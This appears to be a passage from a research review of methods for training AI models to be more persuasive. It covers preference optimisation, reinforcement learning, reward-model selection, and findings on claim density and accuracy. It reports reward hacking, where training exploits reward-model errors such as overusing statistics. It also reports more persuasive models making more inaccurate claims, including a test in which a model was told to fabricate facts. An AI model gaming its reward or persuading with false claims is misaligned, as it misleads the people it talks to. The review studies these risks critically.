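Preference optimisation trains the persuading model directly on comparisons. It needs pairs of texts written for the same situation, with a label showing which one did better.

Dalmiere and colleagues made such pairs from the Anthropic dataset, which records how far readers agreed with a claim before and after reading an argument for it. They subtracted the first rating from the second to get a persuasiveness score. They then paired different arguments for the same claim if their scores differed by more than 2, and labelled the one with the higher score as the winner. For the training, they used a method called Identity Preference Optimization. Its loss, again in simpler notation, is

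loss = average of [ log( *p*(*b* | *x*) / *p*₀(*b* | *x*) ) − log( *p*(*w* | *x*) / *p*₀(*w* | *x*) ) − 1/(2τ) ]²

Here *b* is the better text, *w* is the worse text, and *x* is the claim or conversation they both respond to. The model in training gives a whole text the probability *p*. The reference model, a fixed copy of the model from before this stage of training, gives it the probability *p*₀. The first logarithm therefore measures how much more probable the better text has become, and the second does the same for the worse text. The setting τ (tau) controls the target gap between the two logarithms.

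The loss is zero when the difference between the logarithms is exactly 1/(2τ). If τ is 0.5, this target is 1, which means the odds of writing the better text rather than the worse one have grown by a factor of about 2.7. Dalmiere and colleagues tried values of τ from 0.15 to 0.85, which correspond to factors from about 28 down to 1.8. Because the target is fixed, training stops pushing a pair apart after reaching it, which is useful when some labels are wrong.

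Many labels could be wrong. If the illustrative conversations from before, with 3 points of variation in quality and 15 in luck, were paired at random, the conversation with the larger measured change would be the better one only about 56 per cent of the time. Requiring a large difference, as Dalmiere and colleagues did, makes the labels more reliable but leaves fewer pairs.

Live conversations pose a further problem, because both texts must respond to the same *x*, and hardly any two conversations are the same after the first few messages. A developer could get around this by having the model write two replies at the same point and letting a reward model choose the better one. Preference optimisation would then teach the persuading model to write the kinds of reply that the reward model scores highly. The persuading model could then write one good reply instead of 12 candidates, though it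 would also learn the reward model's mistakes.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts. It writes a reply and receives a reward, and the training program makes replies that earned more than expected more probable and those that earned less than expected less probable. The updated model then writes new replies, and the process repeats. Training usually tries to maximise something like

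objective = average of [ *r*(*x*, *y*) − β log( *p*(*y* | *x*) / *p*₀(*y* | *x*) ) ]

Here *y* is a reply the model has written in conversation *x*, and *r*(*x*, *y*) is its reward. As before, *p* and *p*₀ are the probabilities that the model in training and the reference model give to the reply. The rest of the formula is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and β (beta) sets its size. For example, if the model in training is ten times as likely as the reference model to write a reply, the penalty for that reply is 2.3 × β.

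The reward could come from real listeners, who would rate their opinions after each chat. This measures persuasion directly, but every conversation costs money and gives only one noisy result. A reward model is much cheaper because it can score replies in seconds, but reinforcement learning tends to exploit its mistakes. For example, if the reward model gives slightly too much credit to replies with statistics in them, the persuading model will learn to use more and more statistics, and may continue long after they have stopped persuading anyone. The penalty limits how far this can go. The same mistake can affect best-of-k selection, but that method only chooses among replies that the unchanged model has already written.

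Neither Hackenburg and colleagues nor Dalmiere and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a persuader. Dalmiere and colleagues describe the judge in the levers study as a product of reinforcement learning, but its makers trained it to predict how conversations would turn out. Dalmiere and colleagues also describe a system that Mishra and colleagues built in 2022, which did use reinforcement learning. Its reward combined persuasion with emotion, politeness, coherence and a lack of repetition. A model can increase a mixed reward like this by becoming more polite without becoming more persuasive.

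### Which reply deserves the credit?

With all of these methods, it is hard to tell which part of a conversation changed someone's mind. The levers study measured opinions only before and after each conversation. Suppose someone's support for a new railway rises 10 points over seven turns. The third message, about journey times, might have raised it by 14 points, and a patronising sixth message might have lowered it by 4. The record would show only the total, and supervised fine-tuning would teach the model to imitate both messages.

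A reward model that can score unfinished conversations partly solves this problem. If it predicts a 6-point change in the listener's view before a reply and a 9-point change after it, the developer can credit that reply with 3 points. But this credit is only an estimate, and it can confuse cause and effect. A listener who is already changing her mind may say so, and the persuader may respond by thanking her and summing up. The reward model could then learn that summaries persuade people, when they mostly follow persuasion that has already happened.

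Asking people for their opinion after every message would give more detailed data, but it would also interrupt the conversation and keep reminding them that someone is trying to change their minds, which might affect their answers. Simulated listeners can give an opinion after every message, but their answers are only a proxy for those of real people.

Varying the replies at random would be a more reliable test. At some point in each conversation, the program could send half the listeners a summary and the other half a new argument, then compare their final opinions. With the illustrative variation of 15.3 points, it would take about 1,800 conversations in each group to measure the difference to within one point. That would cover only one choice of message at one stage of a conversation, and a persuader makes many such choices.

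## What happened when models were trained on persuasion data and tested on people?

In the levers study, Hackenburg and colleagues tested two of these methods on people. Using a reward model to choose replies made two open models, which anyone can download and retrain, clearly more persuasive. Training models to imitate successful conversations made little or no difference. Dalmiere and colleagues trained a model to write single messages instead of holding conversations. In their experiment, imitation helped, but preference optimisation added no measurable benefit.

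### Where the training data came from

Hackenburg and colleagues chose conversations for supervised fine-tuning from the first round of the levers study. They first discarded conversations with the six weakest models, whose average effect was smaller than that of a static message from GPT-4o. They then predicted each remaining participant's final opinion from their initial opinion, how confident they were, the issue, how much it mattered to them, and details such as age, education, party and trust in AI.

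A conversation counted as a success if the participant ended up much closer to the stance than predicted. The researchers kept the top quarter (10,302 conversations), trained the models on 9,270 of these, and held back 1,032 for testing.

Comparing each result with a prediction keeps conversations with opponents from dominating the training set, but it can't remove the effect of luck. With the illustrative numbers from the previous section, a model that perfectly imitated the top quarter of conversations would become only about 0.75 points more persuasive.

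Hackenburg and colleagues trained the reward model on 56,283 conversations, including those that had not persuaded the participant. They split each one into a series of partial conversations, ending after the first turn, the second turn and so on, and trained the reward model to predict from each how persuasive the whole conversation would be. A seven-turn conversation therefore provided seven training examples. They also trained the reward model to predict the participant's next message, whether the participant had given the latest message a thumbs-up, and how the participant would rate the conversation. These extra tasks helped to stop it from memorising its training data, and the researchers judged it only on how well it predicted persuasion.

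About half of the conversations for both methods came with facts about the listener, so the trained models could work with or without such facts.

### Four versions of two models

In the second round, in March and April 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues used Meta's open language model Llama 3.1 in two sizes, with 8 billion parameters (8B) and 405 billion (405B). They made four versions of each. The base version was trained only on ordinary conversation, and the fine-tuned version was also trained to imitate the 9,270 selected conversations. The other two versions combined each of these with the reward model, which chose the best of 12 candidate replies at every turn.

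Each participant talked to one version, chosen at random. In this two-by-two design, half of the participants talked to a fine-tuned model, half received replies that the reward model had chosen, and a quarter got both. The comparison covers about 19,300 conversations, roughly two-thirds of them with the larger model.

The table shows how many points each version gained over the base version, which had a persuasive effect of 7.3 points.

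| Persuading model | No selection | Best of 12 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation training only | 0 | +2.45 |
| Also fine-tuned on persuasive conversations | +0.39 | +2.58 |

The reward model added an average of 2.32 points, about a third of the base version's effect. A difference of that size in a sample this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The average gain from imitation was 0.26 points, with a margin of error from about −0.2 to 0.7. If imitation had no effect, a difference this large would turn up about 23 per cent of the time. The result doesn't rule out a small benefit, but it makes a gain of even one point unlikely. When the reward model was already choosing the replies, fine-tuning added only about a tenth of a point.

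Fine-tuning made the models' claims more accurate, and participants reported learning slightly more from them, so the training had some effect even though it did not make the models more persuasive.

The imitation result is a little less certain because the study's supplement lists the eight strategy prompts for the base and reward-model versions, but not for the fine-tuned ones. If the fine-tuned models received only a general instruction to persuade, the comparison would mix the effect of training with the effect of the prompts. Some strategies worked better than a general instruction and others worked worse, so the difference in prompts could have hidden a small gain from training or made one appear.

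### The small model and the 51 per cent headline

The reward model raised the 8B model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9. The average gain across both models was 2.3 points, and the 405B model accounts for two-thirds of the conversations, which implies that it gained roughly 2 points from a base of 8.1.

According to the abstract of the levers study, post-training increased persuasiveness "by as much as 51%". The abstract doesn't say which comparison this figure comes from, but only the 8B model fits. Its base version had an effect of 5.92 points, and a 51 per cent increase would bring that to 8.9, which rounds to the reported 9. The average gain for the two Llama models was only 32 per cent.

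The 51 per cent increase is therefore the best case. It came from the weaker of the two models and is large partly because that model started from a low baseline. The same three-point gain would be an increase of only about 25 per cent for the most persuasive model in the study, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, which had an effect of 11.8 points without the reward model.

With the reward model, the 8B model was about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o (an effect of 8.5 points in the same round) and Grok-3 (9.1 points in the third round). It was less persuasive than GPT-4.5 and much less persuasive than the newer GPT-4o.

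In the experiment, the clear gain came from reward modelling, which used the outcomes of good and bad conversations to choose between new replies. *How do AI models persuade?*, the AI Security Institute's own summary of the study, attributes the gains to post-training on "validated examples of persuasive conversations". That wording fits supervised fine-tuning at least as well, so a reader could easily conclude that the model became more persuasive by copying conversations that worked.

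AISI also cites the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o as evidence of how much post-training matters. The newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older one, a bigger difference than the reward model made to the Llama models. Hackenburg and colleagues treat the two versions as equal in scale and attribute the gap to post-training. But OpenAI has not disclosed what that post-training involved, and the training may not have included any data about persuasion. The gap is good evidence that a company can change a model's persuasiveness by several points through post-training, perhaps without meaning to, but it doesn't show much about how useful persuasive conversations are as training data.

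### Why commercial models gained less

Hackenburg and colleagues also used the reward model to choose among commercial models' replies, in both the second and third rounds.

| Models | Round | Candidates per turn | Conversations (approximate) | Gain from reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and 405B | Second | 12 | 19,300 | +2.32 |
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4o (August 2024), GPT-4.5 | Second | 12 | 4,000 | −0.08 |
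| GPT-4o (August 2024 and March 2025), GPT-4.5, Grok-3 | Third | 20 | 18,000 | +0.80 |

The second round found no gain for commercial models. But it had only about 4,000 conversations, so its margin of error was about a point in either direction, and it couldn't rule out the 0.80-point gain found in the third round. The extra candidates probably explain little of the difference between the rounds, because going from 12 candidates to 20 added only a tenth of a point per reply in the previous section's example.

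Hackenburg and colleagues combined the two results, giving more weight to the more precise one, and got a gain of 0.63 points. The gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but it adds only about 6 per cent to the commercial models' average effect of 9.8 points.

They suggest that the gain was small because extensive post-training makes commercial models' replies more alike, so the reward model has less variety to choose from. By the formula from the previous section, this would explain the difference between 0.63 and 2.32 points if the commercial models' candidates varied about a quarter as much as the Llama models' and everything else were equal.

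The reward model may also have been worse at judging replies from some of the commercial models. It was trained on conversations from the first round, which included both Llama models and GPT-4o but not GPT-3.5, GPT-4.5 or Grok-3. A developer could fix this by collecting conversations with the model it wanted to improve, whereas fixing a lack of variety among candidate replies would require a different way of generating them.

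### Is the reward model's gain a lower bound?

Hackenburg and colleagues call the reward model's gain "likely a lower bound" on what the method could achieve, because all the candidates at a given turn came from the same prompt, so the reward model could never replace a weak strategy with a strong one.

The choice of strategy mattered a good deal. Models told to provide information were 2.3 points more persuasive than models simply told to persuade. Moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than the plain instruction to persuade. Keeping the prompt fixed let the researchers separate the reward model's effect from the prompt's, but it also removed much of the variation that the reward model could have used.

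This is a good reason to expect more from the reward model, but not necessarily from the finished chatbot. A developer who knows that information works best can use that prompt every time, without a reward model. If a reward model free to choose among strategies mostly chose information, the developer could get much of its additional gain from the prompt alone. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test selection across prompts, so we don't know how much further gain the reward model would add.

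The study also measured the reward model's effect only right after the conversation. Its one-month follow-up covered the first round, before persuasion training began, so it can't show whether the extra points last as long as the rest of the effect.

### A second test, with written arguments

Dalmiere and colleagues studied 835 US adults, also recruited through Prolific. Participants first answered questions about their age, education, politics and other characteristics, and described a value that mattered to them. The models used these answers to tailor their texts.

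Each participant then considered ten issues, such as whether to keep the penny in circulation, add seats to the Supreme Court, or make Washington, DC and Puerto Rico states. For each issue, participants rated how much they agreed with a statement, spent at least 45 seconds reading a text, and rated their agreement again. The researchers averaged each person's ten changes in agreement into one score.

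The researchers started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that someone had altered to refuse fewer requests, and trained it in three stages. They first trained it to imitate web pages about conspiracy theories, then to imitate persuasive arguments from Anthropic's dataset, each paired with the claim it supported. The third stage was preference optimisation on pairs of better and worse arguments from the same dataset.

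One group of participants read texts from the model after the first stage, another after the second and another after the third. A fourth group read texts by GPT-4, and the control group read only a one-sentence statement of each claim, such as "The penny should stay in circulation."

| What participants read | People | Average change | Change minus control |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence statement (control) | 156 | 0.056 | – |
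| Model trained on conspiracy pages | 164 | 0.103 | 0.046 |
| Same model, then trained on persuasive arguments | 175 | 0.178 | 0.122 |
| Same model, then trained with preference optimisation | 176 | 0.185 | 0.129 |
| GPT-4 | 164 | 0.055 | −0.002 |

Training on persuasive arguments increased the average change by 0.076 compared with the previous stage. This is a Cohen's *d* of 0.30, or 0.30 standard deviations of people's scores. Cohen's *d* is Hedges' g without the correction for small samples. If the training had no effect, a difference this large would appear less than 1 per cent of the time.

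Dalmiere and colleagues report a relative increase of 73 per cent, based on raw changes of 0.178 and 0.103. Subtracting the control group's change from both, as the definition of a persuasive effect requires, raises the increase to more than 160 per cent. Both percentages are high because the conspiracy-trained model was barely more persuasive than a single sentence. Neither measures how persuasive the improved model was in absolute terms.

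### How large was the change, and in which direction?

The absolute size of the gain is hard to establish because Dalmiere and colleagues describe a continuous scale of agreement without giving its endpoints. If it ran from 1 to 5, like their scale for political orientation, the gain of 0.076 would be worth about 2 points on a 100-point scale, a slight improvement. If it ran from 0 to 1, the gain would be worth nearly 8 points, more than the reward model achieved in the levers study.

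The direction is easier to infer. A positive score means someone came to agree more with the statement. The longer texts presumably argued for the statement, because the control sentences all assert it and the second stage trained the model to make the text it received more persuasive. Dalmiere and colleagues don't confirm this or mention reversing any scores. If some texts argued against the statement, successful persuasion by those texts would have lowered the average change, and the table would understate the effect.

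They also don't report how many arguments or pairs they used in training, so readers can't calculate the gain in persuasion per example or compare the size of the training set with the 9,270 conversations in the levers study.

They also did not preregister the experiment, which they acknowledge as an oversight. They say they fixed their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data, but no public record lets readers check this. Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered all three rounds of the levers study.

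The planned analysis assumed that a person's initial opinion had the same influence on the result in every group, but in the data this influence differed between groups. Dalmiere and colleagues therefore added an analysis that estimated the effects separately for people with low, medium and high initial agreement. It suggests that training on persuasive arguments helped most with people who initially agreed least, with a gain of 0.146 at low agreement and 0.019 at high agreement. This would fit the levers study, where opponents moved further than supporters.

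But some other estimates from this analysis don't match the averages. For people in the middle, it puts GPT-4 ahead of the control sentence by 0.127, although the two groups' average changes were almost identical. It also puts the preference-optimised model 0.121 behind the model from the previous stage, whose average was slightly lower. Dalmiere and colleagues don't explain these discrepancies, so the simple averages are the safer guide.

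### Did preference optimisation fail?

Preference optimisation added 0.007 to the average change, a *d* of 0.03, easily small enough to be due to chance. But the experiment couldn't measure small gains. Based on the spread of scores in each group, the margin of error on the difference runs from about −0.05 to 0.06, so preference optimisation could have added more than half as much as imitation did, or taken away a similar amount. Dalmiere and colleagues point out that failing to find a difference doesn't show that the two models were equally persuasive.

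They offer several possible reasons for the lack of a clear gain. The preference pairs came from the same dataset as the imitation stage, so the model may already have learned most of what it could from that data. Learning to favour one argument over another may also not directly produce larger average changes of opinion.

Another reason could be how they chose the training settings. They tried several combinations and had another language model check whether the output was coherent. This check helps avoid a badly damaged model, but it doesn't identify which settings produce the most persuasive one.

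The result also provides little evidence about the reward model in the levers study. Dalmiere and colleagues didn't choose among candidate replies, and Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test preference optimisation, so the two studies don't contradict each other on this point.

### Why did GPT-4 do no better than a sentence?

Dalmiere and colleagues found no effect for GPT-4, which is odd because in the levers study a 200-word message from GPT-4o had an effect of 6.1 points, and one from GPT-4.5 had an effect of 6.9. They suggest that a general-purpose model may be no more persuasive than ordinary informative text unless the model is given personal information or a carefully written prompt. But they had given GPT-4 personal information and instructed it to persuade.

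The trained model clearly did better than GPT-4 in this test, but GPT-4 performed far below what similar models have achieved elsewhere, so the experiment is weak evidence that a small trained model is generally more persuasive than GPT-4. GPT-4's lower performance here could come from the prompt, the length or style of the texts, the issues or the version of the model.

Dalmiere and colleagues also report that, in the reinforcement-learning system that Mishra and colleagues built, a specialised model that added emotion to the messages achieved a donation rate of 67 per cent. None of the models had more than 500 million parameters. The donation rate doesn't measure the persuasive effect, because some people would have donated anyway.

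### Why the studies may disagree about imitation

Imitation added almost nothing in the levers study but had a clear effect in the experiment by Dalmiere and colleagues. The most important difference may be the models used for comparison. The base models in the levers study had learned to hold ordinary conversations, could follow instructions to persuade, and already moved opinions by 7.3 points. Dalmiere and colleagues compared their model with an earlier version that had most recently learned to write like a conspiracy website and had not yet been trained to turn a claim into an argument. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to argue for a claim at all, rather than from learning to do it more persuasively.

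Dalmiere and colleagues didn't compare the trained model with an ordinary version of Llama 3.1 8B given a good persuasive prompt, which would have been a fairer test of persuasion training. They report that even the altered model still refused some persuasive requests before the first stage of training, which is why they began with the conspiracy pages.

The models also had different amounts to learn from the training data. In the levers study, the selected conversations came from models that were already fairly persuasive, including the 405B model itself. No model in the first round had a larger average effect than the 405B model, so the 405B model could improve only by copying what had made the best conversations better than the rest, and most of that was probably luck. The 8B model could learn from models more persuasive than itself, but it accounts for only a third of the conversations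 in the combined result. If imitation had raised the 8B model's effect by 0.8 points and done nothing for the 405B model, the average gain would have been only about 0.26 points.

Dalmiere and colleagues' model didn't need data that separated the best arguments from merely good ones. Even average arguments were probably better examples of persuasive writing than the web pages it had trained on before.

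The format may have mattered too. Dalmiere and colleagues trained their model to turn a claim into a single text and tested it on much the same task. In a conversation, a persuader has to respond to what the other person writes, and a good reply to someone worried about train fares may be useless to someone worried about noise.

The two effect sizes are also less comparable than they appear. Dalmiere and colleagues averaged each person's changes over ten issues, which cancels out some of the random variation on individual issues and makes *d* larger. The *d* for a single issue could be between about 0.1 and 0.3, depending on how much variation cancels out. The margins of error in the levers study imply that people's final opinions had a typical spread of about 15 points after allowing for their initial opinions. A gain of 0.26 points is therefore a *d* of about 0.02, with a margin of error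 that reaches about 0.05. The studies still differ, but the gap may be much smaller than the one between 0.30 and 0.02.

Chance could account for part of it. Dalmiere and colleagues compared two groups totaling 339 people, and the margin of error puts the gain anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.13, so the true gain could be less than a third of their estimate. Small experiments also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect, because a modest effect is more likely to be detected when chance has inflated it. The levers study compared over 50 times as many conversations and had a much narrower margin of error.

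The choice of issues may also have made a difference. Dalmiere and colleagues took their ten issues from those on which opinions had changed most in an earlier experiment, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. Across all five groups, opinions changed most on statehood for Washington, DC and Puerto Rico (0.22 on average) and least on whether social media makes people stupid (0.02). Dalmiere and colleagues suspect that people have firmer opinions on subjects they know from daily life. The levers study used hundreds of British issues in its second round, so a few easily changed opinions would have had little effect on its result.

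The levers study is the closer guide for a developer whose model can already argue a case when asked, and it suggests that imitation alone would add less than a point. Researchers could test why the studies disagree by fine-tuning the same ordinary chatbot on both datasets and measuring its effect on the same issues, in single messages and in conversations. If Anthropic's arguments still produced a clear gain, the data would probably explain the disagreement. If they didn't, the unusual starting point in Dalmiere and colleagues' experiment would be the better explanation.

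## What do the more persuasive models do differently?

The reward model could pick out more persuasive replies, but its scores don't explain why those replies worked better. In the levers study, Hackenburg and colleagues propose that the more persuasive models give people more information. They measure this as information density, the number of fact-checkable claims a model makes in a conversation. For example, "The railway will cost £40 billion" counts because someone could look it up, but "We owe it to our children" doesn't.

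### How the researchers counted claims

The researchers used GPT-4o to list every fact-checkable claim in 668,823 messages from the persuasive conversations. It found 466,769, or about 0.7 per message. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), and the researchers counted anything above 50 as accurate.

To check GPT-4o's counts and accuracy scores, the researchers gave 198 of the messages to two professional fact-checkers. The fact-checkers' average counts had a correlation of 0.87 with GPT-4o's, and their accuracy scores 0.84. That is good agreement, but all 198 messages came from one model, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the counts could be less reliable for models that write differently.

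The researchers also repeated the analysis using participants' own ratings of how much they had learned, and found much the same pattern. This makes a counting error less likely to explain the result, although people may say they learned a lot because the conversation convinced them.

### Eight ways to argue

The main evidence comes from the eight prompts, which the researchers assigned at random. In the table, effects are averaged over the whole study, and claim counts come from the third round.

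| Strategy | What the prompt asked for | Effect compared with basic prompt (points) | Claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Plenty of facts and evidence | +2.29 | 21.8 |
| Mixed | Any of the other strategies, as the model saw fit | +1.37 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Techniques from debates in the UK Parliament | +1.26 | 12.8 |
| Norms | Showing that other people agree | +0.04 | 12.0 |
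| Basic | Being as persuasive as possible | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | Personal experiences and narratives | −0.02 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | Appeals to the listener's own values | −0.78 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Drawing out the listener's views before arguing | −1.53 | 2.4 |

The information prompt had a persuasive effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the basic prompt. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, the two strategies that did clearly worse than the basic prompt, also produced the fewest claims. Deep canvassing uses its first messages to ask questions, which leaves less of a seven-turn conversation for arguments.

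The norms prompt is an exception. In the third round, it produced nearly three times as many claims as the basic prompt but was 0.9 points less persuasive. A claim that most people support a policy can be checked, but it gives no reason why the policy is good. The content of the claims probably matters as well as their number.

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI may be especially bad at stories and moral appeals, for example because people find it less empathetic than a human. These results therefore don't show that stories and moral appeals are weak in general.

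### How strong is the link?

Each additional claim was associated with a 0.30-point increase in persuasion (uncertainty range: 0.23 to 0.38), or about three points for every ten claims.

In the preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues put the correlation between claims and persuasion at 0.76, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99. The accepted manuscript has 0.77, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99. The true correlation could therefore be anywhere from close to zero to almost perfect. The interval is so wide because the correlation is calculated from only eight strategies. The slope looks more precise because it uses 32 averages, one for each strategy in each of four sets of conversations, but these still come from only eight prompts.

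In a broader analysis, the researchers predicted the number of claims for every combination of model, training, prompt and personalisation, then tested how well that number predicted people's final opinions. It explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect between combinations, and 75 per cent among commercial models. These figures don't measure how far claims explain why one person changes her mind and another doesn't.

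The slope of 0.30 points per claim also doesn't hold however many claims the model makes. In the third round, the information prompt produced 17.5 more claims than the basic prompt, which would add about 5 points at that rate, but it added 2.8. Listeners may be able to take in only so many claims, or the model may make its best arguments first.

### Did the reward model just choose more facts?

Choosing replies with the reward model clearly made the two Llama models more persuasive and raised the number of claims they made by 1.15 per conversation. For the commercial models in the third round, it added only 0.32 claims per conversation and increased persuasion less. Both results fit the idea that persuasion training works by increasing information density.

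But the extra claims are too few to explain the whole gain. At 0.30 points per claim, 1.15 extra claims would add about 0.35 points, or 15 per cent of the 2.3 points that the Llama models gained. If that rate is even roughly right, most of the gain came from something else. The reward model may have favoured claims that answered the listener's objection, or a better tone, and counting claims would not measure either. Training models on the outcomes of conversations may therefore teach them something that telling them to use more facts does not.

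Models may also be becoming more information-dense without any such training. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment that tested a newer model using a prompt and 60 issues from the levers study. The model made 2.01 claims per message, nearly three times the average in the levers study. That average covers all eight strategies and several small, weak models, so the newer model probably accounts for only part of the difference.

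### More claims, less accuracy

The fact-checking model rated 81 per cent of all claims in the levers study as accurate, but the proportion was lower for some of the most persuasive combinations. The table compares commercial models' third-round results under the information prompt with their results under the other seven prompts.

| Model | Claims per conversation | Percentage accurate | Persuasive effect (points) |
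|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78 → 62 | 11.8 → 15.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82 → 72 | 10.5 → 15.5 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90 → 84 | 8.5 → 10.4 |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73 → 45 | 9.0 → 11.8 |

People who talked to the newer GPT-4o under the information prompt heard more accurate claims and more inaccurate ones. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 17 accurate claims per conversation, up from 7, and 10 or 11 inaccurate ones, up from 2.

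Grok-3 made the most claims but was less persuasive than GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o. Its poor accuracy doesn't fully explain this. Grok-3 and GPT-4.5 each made about 16 accurate claims per conversation under the information prompt, yet GPT-4.5 was 3.7 points more persuasive.

The reward model made the Llama models more persuasive but slightly less accurate, lowering their accuracy by 2.22 percentage points. Imitating successful conversations raised their accuracy by 4.89 percentage points and barely changed how persuasive they were.

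A model can be more persuasive without being less accurate, though. Among the open models that the researchers had trained in the same way for ordinary conversation, larger models were both more persuasive and more accurate. In the first round, 40 per cent of the smallest model's claims were accurate, compared with 74 per cent of the largest model's. A model that has learned more facts can presumably supply more of them without making any up.

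The absolute accuracy figures are also less certain than comparisons within a round. GPT-4.5 scored 70 per cent in the second round and 81 per cent in the third, and the older GPT-4o's score rose by a similar amount.

### What happened when a model was told to lie

Inaccurate claims could help make a model persuasive, since an invented statistic can be more striking than a real one. Or they could be a by-product of asking a model for many facts, if it runs out of accurate ones and starts to guess.

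To test this, Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information and compared it with the same model given the ordinary information prompt. The instruction made the model's claims less accurate but no more persuasive. Its persuasive effect was 0.73 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

This was a weak test, because the instruction to lie raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Conversations under the information prompt averaged about nine claims in that round, so the increase amounts to one extra false claim in every four or five conversations. Even if false claims were much more persuasive than true ones, the experiment would probably have missed the difference. Telling this model to lie didn't make it more persuasive, but the experiment doesn't show how persuasive a model could be if it lied freely and skilfully.

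The researchers also found that, across all the combinations, inaccurate claims weren't associated with more persuasion in any round when the total number of claims stayed the same. In the third round, an additional accurate claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion, and an additional inaccurate one with almost none. But this analysis compares different models, and one that makes many false claims may be less persuasive for other reasons, as Grok-3 seems to have been.

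In their later comparison of AI with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally linked to persuasion. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the total number of claims explained 89 per cent of the variation in how persuasive they were, and the number of accurate claims explained 75 per cent. People mostly couldn't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

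This evidence fits the by-product explanation better than the idea that falsehood itself makes a model more persuasive. That is still not very reassuring, because if listeners respond to false claims about as readily as true ones, training a model only to persuade doesn't reward accuracy.

### Are the claims really the cause?

Hackenburg and colleagues randomised the prompts but not the number of claims. The experiment therefore shows that the information prompt makes models more persuasive, but it can't show that the extra claims are the reason, because the same prompt may also make replies longer, better organised or more authoritative.

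Length is another possible explanation. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) notes that asking a model for different persuasive styles changes how much it writes, and that forcing it to write less can make it less persuasive. But when Hackenburg and colleagues analysed the number of claims and the number of words together in the comparison with experts, the number of claims was more strongly linked to persuasion. A confident style didn't explain the AI's advantage. The AI used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, but also fewer hedging words, and controlling for both didn't reduce its advantage.

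In that comparison, the AI held to human speed and length was only as persuasive as the coached debaters, even though it made about 12 claims per conversation and they made fewer than five. The number of claims alone doesn't easily explain this. Each of the debaters' claims must have been more persuasive, or they must have persuaded people in some other way.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested several of these explanations by changing one instruction at a time. They asked 1,290 American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then had GPT-4 argue against it. The table shows the average fall in belief, on a 100-point scale, for four of the eight versions. These are before-and-after changes, without subtracting any change in a control group, so they are useful mainly for comparing the versions.

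| Version | What changed | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | – | 10.9 |
| Inform only | GPT-4 gave facts without trying to persuade | 11.6 |
| Concise | GPT-4 kept its replies as short as it could | 13.8 |
| No facts | GPT-4 persuaded without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Instructing GPT-4 not to use facts removed about two-thirds of the effect. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, and the result is clearer than those of the election experiments by Lin and colleagues, where a similar instruction clearly weakened the chatbot for only one candidate. But the instruction also removed reasoning and sources, and GPT-4 used analogies and appeals to empathy instead. Costello and colleagues therefore describe "facts" here as a bundle of related features.

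The concise version is the better test of whether the number of claims matters. It cut the length from 1,226 words to 588 and the number of claims per conversation from 26 to 18. If each claim added 0.30 points, losing 8.5 claims should have made the fall in belief about 2.6 points smaller. Instead, the fall was an estimated 2.7 points larger, with a margin of error from 1.5 points smaller to 6.9 points larger, so the predicted reduction is just outside that range.

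That doesn't refute the levers study. Costello and colleagues used a different model to count claims, and could reliably detect only gaps of at least about six or seven points between versions. A conspiracy theory is also a belief about what happened, so one good piece of evidence may be enough to undermine it, whereas support for a policy can rest on many separate considerations. Still, the result suggests that beyond a certain point, using the right facts matters more than adding more facts.

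Apparent expertise may also play a part. Belief fell more in conversations where GPT-4 cited sources and expert consensus, even after the researchers adjusted for the amount of factual rebuttal. This link was not clearly weaker than the one for factual rebuttal. However, people whose belief had fallen mostly credited the AI's facts and logic, and far fewer mentioned its expertise or trustworthiness. Building rapport and telling stories had no clear link with the change in belief.

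A more direct experiment would fix the length of each reply and randomise how many claims it contained and how many of those were true. That would separate the effects of length, number of claims and accuracy, which the levers study changed together.

### Could training reward accuracy as well?

A developer could subtract a penalty for each false claim from the reward model's prediction:

score = predicted opinion change − λ × number of inaccurate claims

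Here λ (lambda) sets how many points of persuasion the developer would give up to avoid one false claim. Suppose one candidate reply has a predicted effect of 3.0 points and contains two false claims, while another has a predicted effect of 2.8 points and contains none. The first reply scores higher when λ is 0, but when λ is 0.2 its score falls to 2.6, below the second reply's 2.8.

If false claims are no more persuasive than true ones, this might reduce persuasion only slightly, as long as some of the candidates are accurate. But checking every claim in a dozen or more candidates per turn would be slow and expensive. The developer could instead check claims in advance and use the results in preference optimisation or reinforcement learning, so that the model learned to write accurate replies. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't try this, so we can't tell from the levers study how much less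 persuasive a model would be if it had to be accurate.

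## Can models learn persuasion from simulated audiences, engagement or user approval?

Measuring changes of opinion is expensive, and proxy signals are much cheaper. A language model can play the listener at any hour, social media posts already have likes, and chatbot users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down without being paid.

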